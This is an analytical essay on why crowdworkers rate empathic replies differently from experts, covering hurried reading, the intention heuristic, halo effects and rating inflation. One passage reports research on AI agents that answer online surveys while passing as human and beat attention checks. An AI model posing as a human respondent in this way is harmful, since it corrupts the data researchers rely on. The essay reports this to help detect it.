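Kumar and colleagues report no reading times for the crowdworkers, but Karpinska and colleagues measured reading times for short stories in 2021. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and had workers rate stories written in response by people and by GPT-2, an early language model whose plots soon became incoherent. Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt. For the main comparisons, the researchers admitted only workers who were in English-speaking countries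 and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%.

Amazon's clock could not be used to measure time per story, because workers open several tasks at once and the clock runs on all of them. For one worker, it showed an average of 360 seconds per story, while the gaps between that worker's submissions averaged 22 seconds. Measured by these gaps, workers whose median time was under 40 seconds supplied 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. An even stricter entry requirement of 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate helped little, as workers this fast still supplied 35% of the ratings.

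On one day, dropping the fast workers raised the average coherence rating of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. If the fast workers supplied 42% of that day's ratings, their average was about 3.4, much closer to the midpoint of the scale. Their haste therefore made good writing look worse, as would be expected if some of them answered at random. Dropping them barely changed the ratings for relevance or likability.

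The scores for GPT-2's stories are harder to explain by haste. Each worker took part in only one experiment, so the people who rated the stories separately were not the ones who rated them side by side. The ranges cover three days on which Karpinska and colleagues ran the same experiment.

| | Workers, one story at a time | Workers, both stories side by side | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, human-written | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.83 | 4.38 |
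| Coherence, GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 3.73 |
| Relevance, human-written | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.49 | 3.82 |
| Relevance, GPT-2 | 3.44 | 2.70 | 2.54 |

(The paper's text compares the teachers' scores for GPT-2 with the workers' scores for human-written stories. The figures above come from its table of results.)

Teachers rated GPT-2's stories 2.54 for relevance, while workers rated them 3.44. Random clicking can't explain the difference, since it would have raised the average to 3 at most. When workers saw a human-written story for the same prompt next to GPT-2's, their score for GPT-2 fell to 2.70. These workers had met the same entry requirements and earned slightly less per story ($0.35 for two), so the score probably fell because they could compare the two stories, not because they were more diligent.

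Raters may also learn the scale through experience. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to it, while most of the workers rated only one or two. The experts in the empathy study had 50 conversations from each dataset to learn theirs. Lend an Ear's 150 annotators shared 150 conversations, with a median of three raters for each, so most of them probably rated only a few. Someone who carefully rates three conversations may still not know what kind of conversation deserves a 2.

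Experts have lapses too. When two of the teachers reviewed together the stories they had disagreed about most, one of them rejected their own earlier rating in about 20% of cases because they had made a mistake.

### Signs of attention in the empathy ratings

Crowdworkers agreed with the experts least in Perceived Empathy, even though the conversations in Lend an Ear are typically much longer. This suggests that partial reading was not the main problem, because it should have lowered agreement most on the longest conversations. Other differences between the datasets could still be hiding an effect of length.

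The written explanations are evidence against simple neglect. The freelancer who cited "I reconnected with an old friend" as a sign of understanding had read at least that line, as had the four crowdworkers who disagreed about "we all wish things were different" with theirs. The crowdworker who took "we all wish things were different" as encouragement to elaborate may well have been careless, but the others seem more likely to have had a different idea of what counts as empathy. But a few chosen examples can't rule out neglect elsewhere.

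To test how much attention matters, researchers could randomly split crowdworkers into two groups, give both the same conversations, and make one group keep each conversation on screen for a minute before answering. If rushing makes the ratings noisier, the slower group should agree better with the experts, and its average ratings should move away from the midpoint, up on some items and down on others. Kumar and colleagues didn't run such an experiment. Karpinska and colleagues measured time but didn't control it, and they weren't studying empathy. The argument that inattention affects empathy ratings therefore relies on analogy with other tasks.

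### Attention checks and language models

Researchers usually look for careless respondents with attention checks, questions whose right answer is obvious to anyone who reads them. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, the checks included naming the colour mentioned in the consent form, choosing "strongly agree" when told to, and answering a question about colour blindness that offered a type that doesn't exist. People who fail such checks also tend to rush through surveys, according to research reviewed in *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*.

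Crowdworkers can fail attention checks at high rates. *COMPASS* (2022), a paper on software for novelists, reports that in 2019 Ippolito and colleagues hid a check among 11 questions in a task about filling gaps in stories, and that workers did hardly better on it than if they had guessed. Passing a check shows only that the worker read it, and the same worker may still have skimmed the conversation.

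Passing an attention check may no longer show that a person was paying attention. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks at a pace that looked human, so reading time is a weaker safeguard too. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding, but language models follow complicated instructions well.

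Westwood showed that this is possible but did not measure how often it happens. To estimate that, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests, none of them an ordinary attention check, detected agents and rarely flagged people by mistake. The researchers then used those five on samples of 76 to 205 respondents from seven online platforms.

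| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Some people who failed the tests may have looked up answers or pasted text. The tests can also miss a person who asks a chatbot for help and types in the answer. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted, or tried to, on a page with an open question. Neither figure is much evidence about how people tick a number on a scale, but the Lend an Ear annotators also had to explain their ratings in writing.

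A preprint by Andrew Gordon and colleagues gives much lower figures, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports. They flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Gordon works for Prolific, which paid for the study and built the detector. Westwood objects to that financial stake and to outsiders being unable to examine the tool. The participants also had good approval records, which may be another reason for the low numbers. Mechanical Turk did worst by a wide margin in both studies.

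The flagged responses in Gordon's study showed low comprehension and consistency, while the chatbots he tested for comparison did better than humans on nearly every measure, so he concludes that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Leib Litman told the Association for Psychological Science that many apparent bots are workers abroad who speak little English and want the money. Such a worker might pay full attention and still be unable to tell whether a reply is comforting or condescending.

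Researchers who collect empathy ratings need different safeguards against scripts, chatbots and hurried workers, although the incentive behind all three is much the same. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes the people who deploy survey agents as participants trying to earn a few dollars. An agent saves them effort, as the 13-second reading did for the worker in 2021, but its answers may look careful.

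Zhang and colleagues found that suspect responses can shift an average. Respondents who failed the tests rated the use of AI in surveys as more ethical than those who passed (2.47 against 1.04). But people who use AI to answer surveys presumably find it more acceptable, so judgments of a stranger's kindness may not shift in the same way.

Crowdworkers' use of chatbots can't have produced the gap in Empathetic Dialogues or EPITOME, whose ratings date from 2018 and 2020, and it is an unlikely cause in the two later datasets, Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main LLM judge in the study by Kumar and colleagues, agreed with the experts at a median of 0.60 across the 21 questions. Its agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.46 on any question in the two later datasets, and was between 0.06 and 0.13 on the six questions about how the recipient would feel. If many crowdworkers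 had used a comparable model to do their ratings, their scores should have been closer to Gemini's, and so to the experts'. But a weaker model, or one prompted without the three expert-scored examples that Gemini was given, might have scored differently.

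## Judging the intention instead of the wording

Even crowdworkers who read a whole conversation can score it differently from experts, because the two groups may be judging different things. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters follow the saying "it's the thought that counts" and give supporters the benefit of the doubt. Raters using this intention heuristic would score a message by how well-meaning its writer seems rather than by the effect of its words. This should raise scores on supportive items and lower them on unsupportive ones, whereas random clicking pulls all scores towards the middle of the scale.

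### An easier question

People who face a hard question sometimes answer an easier one without noticing. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, call this attribute substitution. It tends to happen when the intended judgment is difficult, a related one comes to mind more readily, and the person doesn't stop to check.

Suppose someone writes that they are having surgery next week and are terrified, and a friend answers, "You'll be fine, you're strong." A rater then rates, from 1 to 5, how much the reply shows an understanding of the person's feelings.

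To answer that question, the rater has to work out what the person expressed (terror about an operation) and look for it in the reply. The reply mentions neither. "You're strong" suggests the friend has noticed there is something to cope with, but not that the friend has understood what it is. The reply earns a 1 or a 2 on its wording alone.

The rater can much more easily judge whether the friend means well. The friend wrote back, gave a compliment and wants the person to feel better, so the friend obviously means well, and that feels like a 4 to the rater. The rater enters the 4 under "understanding" without noticing that they have answered a different question.

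Judging support by the supporter's intention is reasonable in daily life, where people who mean well probably give better support than people who don't. It works badly on these datasets because most of the supporters meant well. If goodwill hardly varies between conversations, scores based on it will be high and will do little to separate the better replies from the worse. Judging by intention could therefore produce inflated scores and poor agreement with experts.

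Researchers can test for substitution by asking different people the hard question and the easy one. In 1973, Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, rather dull and fond of corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in them. The two average rankings correlated at 0.97. The second group had good reason to distrust the sketch and should have relied mainly on how many students each field had. That would have produced a very different ranking, because the sketch tended to fit smaller fields better (resemblance and estimated size correlated at −0.65).

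An equivalent test for empathy would need replies in which goodwill and skilful wording don't occur together, such as a clumsy message from a devoted brother and a polished one from a bored employee. One group of crowdworkers would rate how well each writer meant, and another would rate how much understanding the words showed. If the second group's scores followed the first group's more closely than the experts', that would be good evidence that crowdworkers judge the intention in place of the wording. Kumar and colleagues had no ratings of goodwill, so they could not make this comparison.

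Even a close match would leave some doubt, because the raters might not have swapped questions. Hardly any psychology student thinks that "likely" means "similar", but plenty of people think that empathy means caring. Researchers could test this by pointing out to the rater that the reply never mentions the fear. A rater who had substituted one question for the other should notice the mistake and lower the score, while one who believes that empathy means caring will keep the 4.

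Expertise doesn't stop the easy answer from coming to mind. Kahneman and Frederick recall a survey of 84 people at psychology conferences in 1969, several of whom had written statistics texts. The respondents trusted small samples too much, although most could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation. A communications professor presumably also feels the kindness in "you're strong". The professor has the advantage of practice in checking the words, but may fail to do so when tired.

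Kumar and colleagues cite one study as evidence that crowdworkers replace complex judgments with simpler ones based on feeling: *Crowdsourced detection of emotionally manipulative language* (Huffaker et al., 2020). The study supports this claim only loosely. It deals with untrained annotators of news-style text, who confuse upsetting subject matter, such as the death of a child, with language that manipulates the reader. These annotators do seem to be judging whether the text is emotional instead of whether it is manipulative. But the study doesn't cover supportive messages, and the mistake makes annotators suspect innocent writers, which is the opposite of giving them the benefit of the doubt.

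### A scale for wording

Communication researchers rate comforting messages by their verbal person-centredness, the degree to which the words acknowledge the other person's feelings, treat them as legitimate and help the person talk them through. The rating doesn't depend on what the writer feels. The usual scale, which Brant Burleson developed, has nine levels in three bands. The invented replies below are all to the person who is terrified of surgery.

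| Band | What the words do | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Deny, criticise or ignore the feelings | "People have this operation every day. Stop working yourself up." |
| Middle | Recognise the feelings indirectly, by sympathy, distraction or explanation | "Ugh, that's rough. Let's watch a film tonight and take your mind off it." |
| High | Name the feelings, accept them and explore them | "Of course you're terrified, you have to hand yourself over to strangers. Which part keeps you awake?" |

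"You'll be fine, you're strong" belongs in the middle band at most. A strict coder might put it in the low band, because telling frightened people that they will be fine implies that they needn't be frightened.

Coders can learn to apply the scale fairly consistently. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which trained annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 on 15-minute conversations, compared with a median of 0.55 for their own experts, who had not practised the four schemes together. The scale gives no credit for sincerity, so a con artist can score higher on it than a loving parent. This makes it useful for explaining why raters disagree, because a rater who judges goodwill and one who judges person-centredness will give the same reply different scores, and both can explain why.

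### When people rely on cues

Burleson and Graham Bodie published a dual-process theory in 2008 about when wording matters to the person receiving support. They adapted it from research on persuasion, where people who think hard about a message respond mainly to its arguments, and others respond to cues such as whether the speaker is likeable. According to the theory, recipients who are willing and able to think about a supportive message are comforted more if it is person-centred. Recipients who are distracted, or who don't much care about the problem, respond to other things, such as who sent the message and how close they are to the sender.

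The theory is about recipients of support, so applying it to crowdworkers is an extrapolation. They do seem likely to meet the conditions for relying on cues, because the trouble belongs to a stranger, they are paid the same however hard they think, and they have had little or no practice in analysing comfort. But a transcript lacks most of the usual cues, such as face, voice and shared history. A rater who wants to know whether the supporter is kind has to infer it from the text, perhaps from a friendly tone, a long reply or a story about the supporter's own life.

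One conversation in the supplement to the study by Kumar and colleagues has such cues. The partner, played by a language model, described being detached and exhausted and said that even ten minutes of yoga felt overwhelming. The supporter answered, "I understand sometimes life gets hard", which claimed understanding without showing any and treated a particular trouble as a general one. The partner then thanked the supporter and said it helped to know that someone understood. Language models thank people for almost anything, but a rater in a hurry could easily take the thanks as proof that the support had worked.

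If the theory carries over, limited effort and the intention heuristic are compatible explanations, because low effort would be one reason raters judge by intention. They still predict different results if researchers set a minimum reading time. If hurried raters judge by goodwill instead of answering at random, slowing them down should lower scores on supportive items and raise scores on unsupportive ones, not just move scores away from the midpoint. If raters sincerely believe that empathy means having good intentions, more time should make little difference.

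### The same words from a different writer

The experiment with random labels showed that people find a reply more empathic when they think a person wrote it. Two other studies varied the label. Yin and colleagues, whose 2024 study supplied the Perceived Empathy questions, separately varied who wrote a reply and who the recipient believed wrote it. Recipients felt more heard after reading the AI's replies than the human ones, but less heard when the label named an AI.

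Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, had an AI write all the replies but told some participants that a person had written theirs. The human label again raised the ratings, mainly for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and less for those that mostly showed an understanding of the situation. This pattern is consistent with readers asking themselves whether anybody really cared, since "I'm so sorry, I feel this with you" means little from a writer who feels nothing, but a summary of someone's predicament can be accurate whoever wrote it.

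The effort a reader infers may matter too, since a person gives up time to write a thoughtful reply and a chatbot doesn't. Labeling a reply "human" can't isolate this effect, because the label also changes what the reader believes about care, sincerity and shared experience.

Participants in both experiments were reading replies to their own troubles, not annotating, which limits what the results can explain. They were asked about their own feelings, so reporting that they felt less heard by a machine wasn't a mistake. But an annotator judging whether the supporter paraphrased anything would be making a mistake if the answer depended on whether the reply was labeled as machine-written.

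Labels also can't directly explain the gap between crowdworkers and experts, because all the supporters in the 200 conversations were people and neither group had reason to think otherwise. Beliefs about the writer could cause the gap only if crowdworkers gave them more weight than experts do, and the label experiments didn't compare the two groups.

The pattern of agreement across the 21 questions offers some evidence of substitution, though it is mixed. Substitution should be most common where the intended judgment is hard, and the crowd agreed least with the experts on questions about how a stranger would feel. It should do the least harm where the easy question and the intended one are nearly the same. EPITOME's item on emotional reactions, which is about the responder's warmth and concern, comes closest to asking whether the writer means well, and the crowd agreed most with the experts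 on that item, at 0.70.

The question about the writer's effort is a counterexample. It also concerns the writer more than the words, yet the crowd's agreement was only 0.34, compared with 0.66 for two experts. The high figure for emotional reactions may reflect the training that EPITOME's freelancers received. Some crowdworkers may have read dismissive replies as validating because they took a generous view of the supporter, or because they had a different idea of what "dismissive" means.

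### Endorsement that lay raters didn't mark

A recent experiment comes closer to the situation of crowdworkers, because its lay participants rated replies to other people's troubles. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had the language model GPT-5.6 Luna answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post three times: with no role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. With a clinical psychologist, the researchers defined nine behaviours that a reply might contain and sorted them into three groups:

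- Soothe covers validating feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth.
- Reframe covers offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction in psychological terms and contradicting a judgment of blame.
- Endorse covers agreeing with the person's guesses about motives or outcomes, agreeing about who is at fault and raising the emotional temperature.

Telling soothing from endorsing is a good test for readers who judge by tone, because both can sound like a friend talking. Someone who replies "It makes sense that you'd feel frustrated" is accepting a feeling, while someone who replies "They clearly don't respect you" is accepting a theory about what another person thinks after hearing only one side.

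Chi and colleagues recruited 94 adults in the United States through Prolific as lay raters. Each read one post and its three replies in random order, marked which of the nine behaviours were present and rated their strength. They learned only afterwards that a language model had written the replies. Each of the 90 replies had about three lay raters. Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme independently coded 60 of the same replies without knowing which role the model had been playing.

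Chi and colleagues emphasise that the lay majority found only 60% of the endorsing behaviours that both experts had marked (18 of 30). The lay majority's specificity was 86%, meaning that it raised a false alarm in 14% of the cases where both experts had found a behaviour absent. Comparing both detections and false alarms across all three groups leads to a somewhat different conclusion.

| | Lay majority marked it when both experts had | Lay majority marked it when neither expert had | Difference |
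|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframe | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorse | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

The differences in the last column are almost identical, so by this measure lay raters could tell whether endorsement was present about as well as they could for soothing. But they marked soothing as present more readily than endorsement, including in two fifths of the cases where the experts agreed there was no soothing.

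That generosity about soothing looks like the empathy inflation that Kumar and colleagues found, and an intention heuristic would produce it. The evidence for it may rest on few cases, though, because most replies did soothe. In the full set of nearly 9,000 replies, the study's LLM judges found each soothing behaviour in 80% to 93% and each endorsing behaviour in 19% to 40%. A rater who had only noticed that supportive replies usually soothe would also say yes to soothing more readily.

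The 60% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 75%, which includes the 67% for reframing. Each of the 30 instances is one behaviour in one reply, and a single reply can contribute up to three instances.

The experts found endorsement difficult too. In the table below, the figure for two lay raters is an intraclass correlation, which measures how consistent single raters are. The other figures are weighted kappas. The two LLM judges were Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5.

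| Who is compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen and expert average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and expert average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay average and Qwen | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Lay average and Claude | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| The two LLM judges | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

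Single lay raters barely agreed with each other about endorsement, but the average of about three of them agreed with the experts' average as well as the two experts agreed with each other (0.41 against 0.40). Averaging raises the first figure, and the confidence interval for the second runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so these figures don't show that lay raters are as good as counsellors. But the experts' clearest advantage in this study was on soothing, where they agreed with each other at 0.80.

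Some of the misses may come from the rubric. Raters first marked whether a behaviour was present and, if it was, rated its strength from 1 to 4. For agreement with the person's guesses, the description of strength 1 begins "No endorsement", and its example is "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate." A counsellor who follows the scale literally will mark that sentence as present at the lowest strength, but a lay rater who marks it absent is, if anything, using the word "endorse" more sensibly. Chi and colleagues don't report the strength of the 12 missed instances.

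The study didn't measure what the lay raters thought of the writers, so we can't tell whether the remaining misses occurred because raters judged the writers' intentions instead of their wording. A rater could have skipped the sentence, or noticed it without grasping the difference between accepting a feeling and accepting an accusation. A rater could also have understood the difference and let the sentence pass because the writer seemed to mean it kindly.

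The intention heuristic doesn't firmly predict how often lay raters will mark endorsement. Goodwill towards the writer should make them mark it less often if they regard it as a fault, but more often if they regard taking a friend's side as part of being supportive, as many people do. Asking raters to highlight the sentence behind each answer, and to say whether it was a good thing to write, would largely show which effect is occurring.

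The lay raters noticed some differences between the replies. They correctly guessed the model's role 48% of the time, against 33% by chance, mostly because they recognised the therapist. Yet they rated the versions about equally helpful, at 2.73 with no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues conclude that a supportive manner can hide what a reply does. This is possible, but the differences were modest. Across the full set, the friend's replies scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the therapist's on endorsement and about 0.3 lower on reframing. The raters could have noticed these differences and still liked both kinds of reply.

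The LLM judges were instructed never to infer intent, which comes close to banning the intention heuristic, and were warned that a gentle sentence can carry a strong moral verdict. Their agreement with the experts about endorsement was 0.63 and 0.65, well above the lay average's 0.41. This comparison can't show how much of that difference would remain if lay raters had to follow the same rule, because language models and Prolific workers differ in a great deal besides their instructions.

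### One good impression, many high scores

A rater can also be generous without thinking about intentions. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that when army officers rated their men on separate qualities, such as intelligence, physique and character, the scores were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be. He called this a halo, meaning that one favourable impression of a man had spread to his other ratings.

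The intention heuristic could be a halo effect that starts from perceived goodwill, but other traits can also produce a halo. Raters may give a supporter extra credit for understanding because the supporter writes elegantly or shares their experience of divorce. To separate the effect of polish from that of goodwill, researchers could add spelling mistakes to a warm reply, which would make it less polished but no less kind. If the empathy score drops, the halo came at least partly from polish.

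Overlapping scores usually indicate a halo effect, and the experts' scores overlapped in the study by Kumar and colleagues. In Perceived Empathy, the overlap is weak evidence of a halo, because "accepted", "affirmed" and "validated" are near-synonyms that any sensible rater would score alike. The overlap was also extreme in Empathetic Dialogues, which is more suspicious because a fluent reply can easily be heartless.

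Figures that high are hard to believe even for a strong halo, and a calculation error may explain part of them. The variance inflation factor, which measures overlap, comes from a regression that should include a constant term. Some common statistical software omits the constant unless the user adds it, which makes the factor very large whenever all the scores are well above zero. If that happened here, the experts' judgments were more distinct than the published figures suggest. Otherwise, the experts were forming something close to a single impression of each conversation, and halo can't explain why their ratings differ from the crowd's.

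By contrast, Chi and colleagues' LLM judges gave endorsement scores that were almost unrelated to their scores for soothing (a correlation of 0.04) and reframing (−0.10), while soothing and reframing were moderately related (0.31). Some of that last overlap is real rather than a halo effect, because telling someone who blames herself that she did nothing wrong both contradicts and comforts her. If the same analysis of the lay ratings showed that people who found a reply soothing also tended to miss its endorsement, that would suggest that warmth was influencing their other answers.

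The order of the questions may also matter. In a 1988 survey by Fritz Strack and colleagues, students reported how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but correlated at 0.66 when the dating question came first, presumably because students still had their love lives in mind when they judged their lives as a whole. Researchers could test for the same effect in empathy ratings by asking half the raters how kind the supporter seemed as the first question and the other half as the last. If kindness predicted scores for understanding much better in the first group, it would show how easily raters can substitute one judgment for the other.

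## Social desirability and lenient scoring

A crowdworker may also see that a reply is poor and score it generously anyway. Kumar and colleagues suggest that one possible motive is the wish to look good, known as social desirability bias. Raters who hurry or judge by intention still report what they think, but a generous rater reports a higher score than they think the reply deserves. That score should therefore change if other people can see it or if it affects somebody's pay, even though the rater's opinion of the reply stays the same.

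### Describing oneself and rating a stranger

Psychologists first studied social desirability bias in questionnaires that ask people about themselves. In 1960, Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a scale of 33 true-or-false statements, many describing conduct that most people approve of but hardly anyone lives up to, such as never hesitating to go out of one's way to help someone in trouble. A person who claims many of these virtues is probably describing who they would like to be. Later researchers, notably Delroy Paulhus, distinguished deliberate image-making from sincere self-flattery, which can occur even when no one else will see the answers.

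In a self-report questionnaire, people describe themselves, and the flattering answer is usually obvious. Annotators describe a stranger's message, and either a high or a low score can be flattering. A 4 for "validating emotions" reflects well on the annotator only indirectly, by suggesting that they see the good in people. A 2 can also reflect well on them by suggesting high standards. Teresa Amabile found in 1983 that readers thought the writers of negative book reviews were more intelligent and expert than the writers of positive ones, but less likeable. So we would expect annotators to score high if they want to seem nice and low if they want to seem discerning.

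Experts may have a stronger wish to seem discerning, since they teach other people to notice the faults in a reply. Social desirability could in principle also widen the gap by making experts score more harshly, but nothing shows that the study's three experts scored harshly for that reason.

Crowdworkers do seem to slant what they say about themselves. A checklist of biases in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* cites a 2012 study by Judd Antin and Aaron Shaw of why people work on Mechanical Turk. Because direct answers may be slanted, Antin and Shaw used a list experiment. One randomly chosen group sees a short list of statements and reports only how many are true of them. Another group sees the same list with one statement added. In an invented example, if the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.6, about half of the second group counted the added statement, although nobody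 can tell which half. If 70% say yes when asked about that statement directly, the extra 20 percentage points are over-reporting.

American workers over-reported all four of the motives in the study, money most of all. Indian workers greatly over-reported a sense of purpose, but under-reported fun and killing time. The American exaggeration about money is surprising, because working for money usually sounds worse than working for fun, though perhaps it sounds more professional. The American result may also have little to do with looking good, since people who say yes to every direct question would over-report every motive. The Indian result is harder to explain that way, because Indian workers under-reported two of the motives.

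Both results concern what workers said about their own motives. The checklist says workers may give wrong labels because other people might examine them, but Antin and Shaw didn't ask anyone to label anything. If outsiders can't reliably guess which motive a worker will want to claim, they should also be careful about assuming that a high empathy score makes the worker who gives it look good.

### Sparing the writer and pleasing the requester

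Leniency is generous scoring for any reason. A rater may want to look kind, but may also not want to hurt or penalise the writer. That second concern is mostly misplaced in these datasets. The Reddit users whose replies became part of EPITOME did not know that a freelancer would score them and had no stake in the result. But a Prolific worker who rates another Prolific worker's conversation for Lend an Ear might easily imagine that a low score would cost the other person a bonus.

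Raters may also worry about their own pay. A requester can reject work, and because empathy is subjective, workers can't know which ratings will be accepted. A harsh score for a plainly friendly message might look careless. The safest score is the one the worker thinks most people would give, which isn't necessarily high. If a question asks how much the supporter dismissed someone's emotions, a nervous worker might assume there was some dismissal to find. Fear of rejection could therefore raise scores on items about unsupportive behavior, whereas kindness to the writer should lower them.

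The study did not measure any of these motives, though they are easy to imagine. The best evidence on leniency comes from people rating each other for work.

### Public and private ratings in a labour market

The average public rating on one online labour market rose from below 4 stars to about 4.8 over nine years, according to *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018). Freelancers may have got better at their jobs, or employers better at choosing them. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) tried to separate such improvements from changes in how people rate. They attribute some of the rise in a marketplace's scores to more satisfied raters, but at least 35% to 45% of it to lower standards.

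In their model, ratings ratchet upward. When the typical freelancer has 4 stars, a 4 does no damage. Some employers give a 5 anyway, out of kindness or to avoid an argument, and the average rises. Future employers now see a 4 as a bad sign, so anyone who doesn't want to harm the freelancer has to give a 5 for ordinary work, which raises the average again. This happens only if readers judge a score by comparing it with other scores and giving a bad score has some downside for the rater.

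Giving a low rating can make the rater feel guilty or cause them trouble. In *Reputation inflation* (2022), the published version of the research, Filippas and colleagues emphasise the rater's desire not to harm the seller. *Boomerang* (2019), a paper about ratings on crowdsourcing platforms, adds fear of retaliation, giving in to complaints, and wanting to let someone keep working on the platform.

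The most useful evidence on the empathy question came when the marketplace introduced a new feedback system. Raters were candid while the new scores were private, but the scores began to inflate when they suddenly became public. oDesk, the freelancing platform now called Upwork, also reported that private feedback predicted later feedback, both public and private, better than public feedback did.

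This is good evidence that raters can hold one opinion and publish another. It doesn't show why they do so, because a public score can damage the freelancer's prospects, provoke the freelancer, and show others how generous the rater is, and any of these could be the motive.

Empathy annotators are in much the same position as the private raters. The writer can't retaliate, the score doesn't appear on anyone's profile, and annotators normally can't see each other's scores, so nothing pushes scores up over time. If the labour-market result carried over directly, annotators would be candid.

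Habit might still inflate crowdworkers' scores. EPITOME's annotators were Upwork freelancers, and people who work where 4 out of 5 is a poor mark may apply that standard to other rating tasks. They did give half the replies the top mark for interpretations. But crowdworkers also came closer to the experts on EPITOME than on any other scheme, which would be surprising if habits from Upwork were a large part of the problem.

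Consequences can also make people less generous. In *Crowd Guilds* (2016), crowdworkers assessed each other's work. When these assessments determined other members' levels in a guild, the average score was lower than in the control group, and the scores tracked how accurate each worker was. In the control group, inflation gave good and bad workers similar averages. A guild member who overrates a colleague helps to promote someone who may not deserve it, whereas an undeserved 5 on a freelancing platform harms a future employer whom the rater will never meet.

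The control group also shows how leniency can damage a ranking. If a rater adds two points to every score on a five-point scale, replies that deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5 receive 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the scale stops at 5. The correlation with the deserved scores falls from 1 to 0.77, even though the rater knew the right order. So leniency could cause some of the scatter in the crowd's scores as well as their high averages.

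### Recipients, crowdworkers and experts

Kumar and colleagues suggested social desirability because of a result from the Perceived Empathy dataset. On the six questions about how a reply made its recipient feel, the crowd's ratings agreed with the recipients' at a median weighted kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts' ratings. The crowd's median agreement with the experts on these questions was 0.18. Crowdworkers therefore agreed more with the recipients than with the experts, and the experts agreed little with either group.

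The recipients mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale. Kumar and colleagues call this empathy inflation too, and suggest that social desirability may have raised both groups' scores and created "artificial similarity" between them. "Inflation" is an odd word for the recipients' scores. A crowdworker's score can be higher than an expert's for the same question, but a recipient who gives a 6 for feeling cared for may have felt that way, or may have been polite because a stranger took the trouble to write. Whether recipients reported their feelings honestly is a separate question from whether those feelings should be the standard.

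A shared upward shift raises kappa by bringing the two groups' averages together. But if crowdworkers and recipients had ranked the replies in unrelated orders, the covariance, and therefore kappa, would have been 0 however similar their averages were. A positive kappa also can't exceed the correlation, because its denominator is at least twice the product of the two standard deviations. A median kappa of 0.33 therefore means that the crowd's median correlation with the recipients was at least 0.33. Some of the similarity is real, since crowdworkers tended to give higher scores to the replies that recipients liked better.

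By the same reasoning, the experts' correlation with the recipients was at least 0.11, but it could have been much higher. Suppose the recipients' scores are spread evenly over 5, 6 and 7, which gives an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.82. I invented the averages, standard deviations and correlations below to roughly reproduce the published kappas.

| Compared with the recipients | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
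|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Experts, if they score much lower | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Experts, if they score a little lower | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

If the experts' average was 3.5, they could have ranked the replies in the recipients' order just as well as the crowd did and still have had a third of the crowd's kappa. Even a perfect correlation with the recipients' scores would have given them a kappa of only 0.27. If their average was 5, they were worse than the crowd at judging which replies the recipients preferred. Kumar and colleagues plot the three groups' scores but don't report their correlations, so we can't tell from the published kappas which is the case. They have put the study's data in a public repository, so the correlations would be quick to calculate.

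The difference between 0.33 and 0.11 is uncertain because it comes from 50 replies and six questions that raters answered almost interchangeably. A high correlation between crowdworkers' and recipients' scores also wouldn't prove that they noticed the same empathy, because both groups might, for example, have given higher scores to longer replies.

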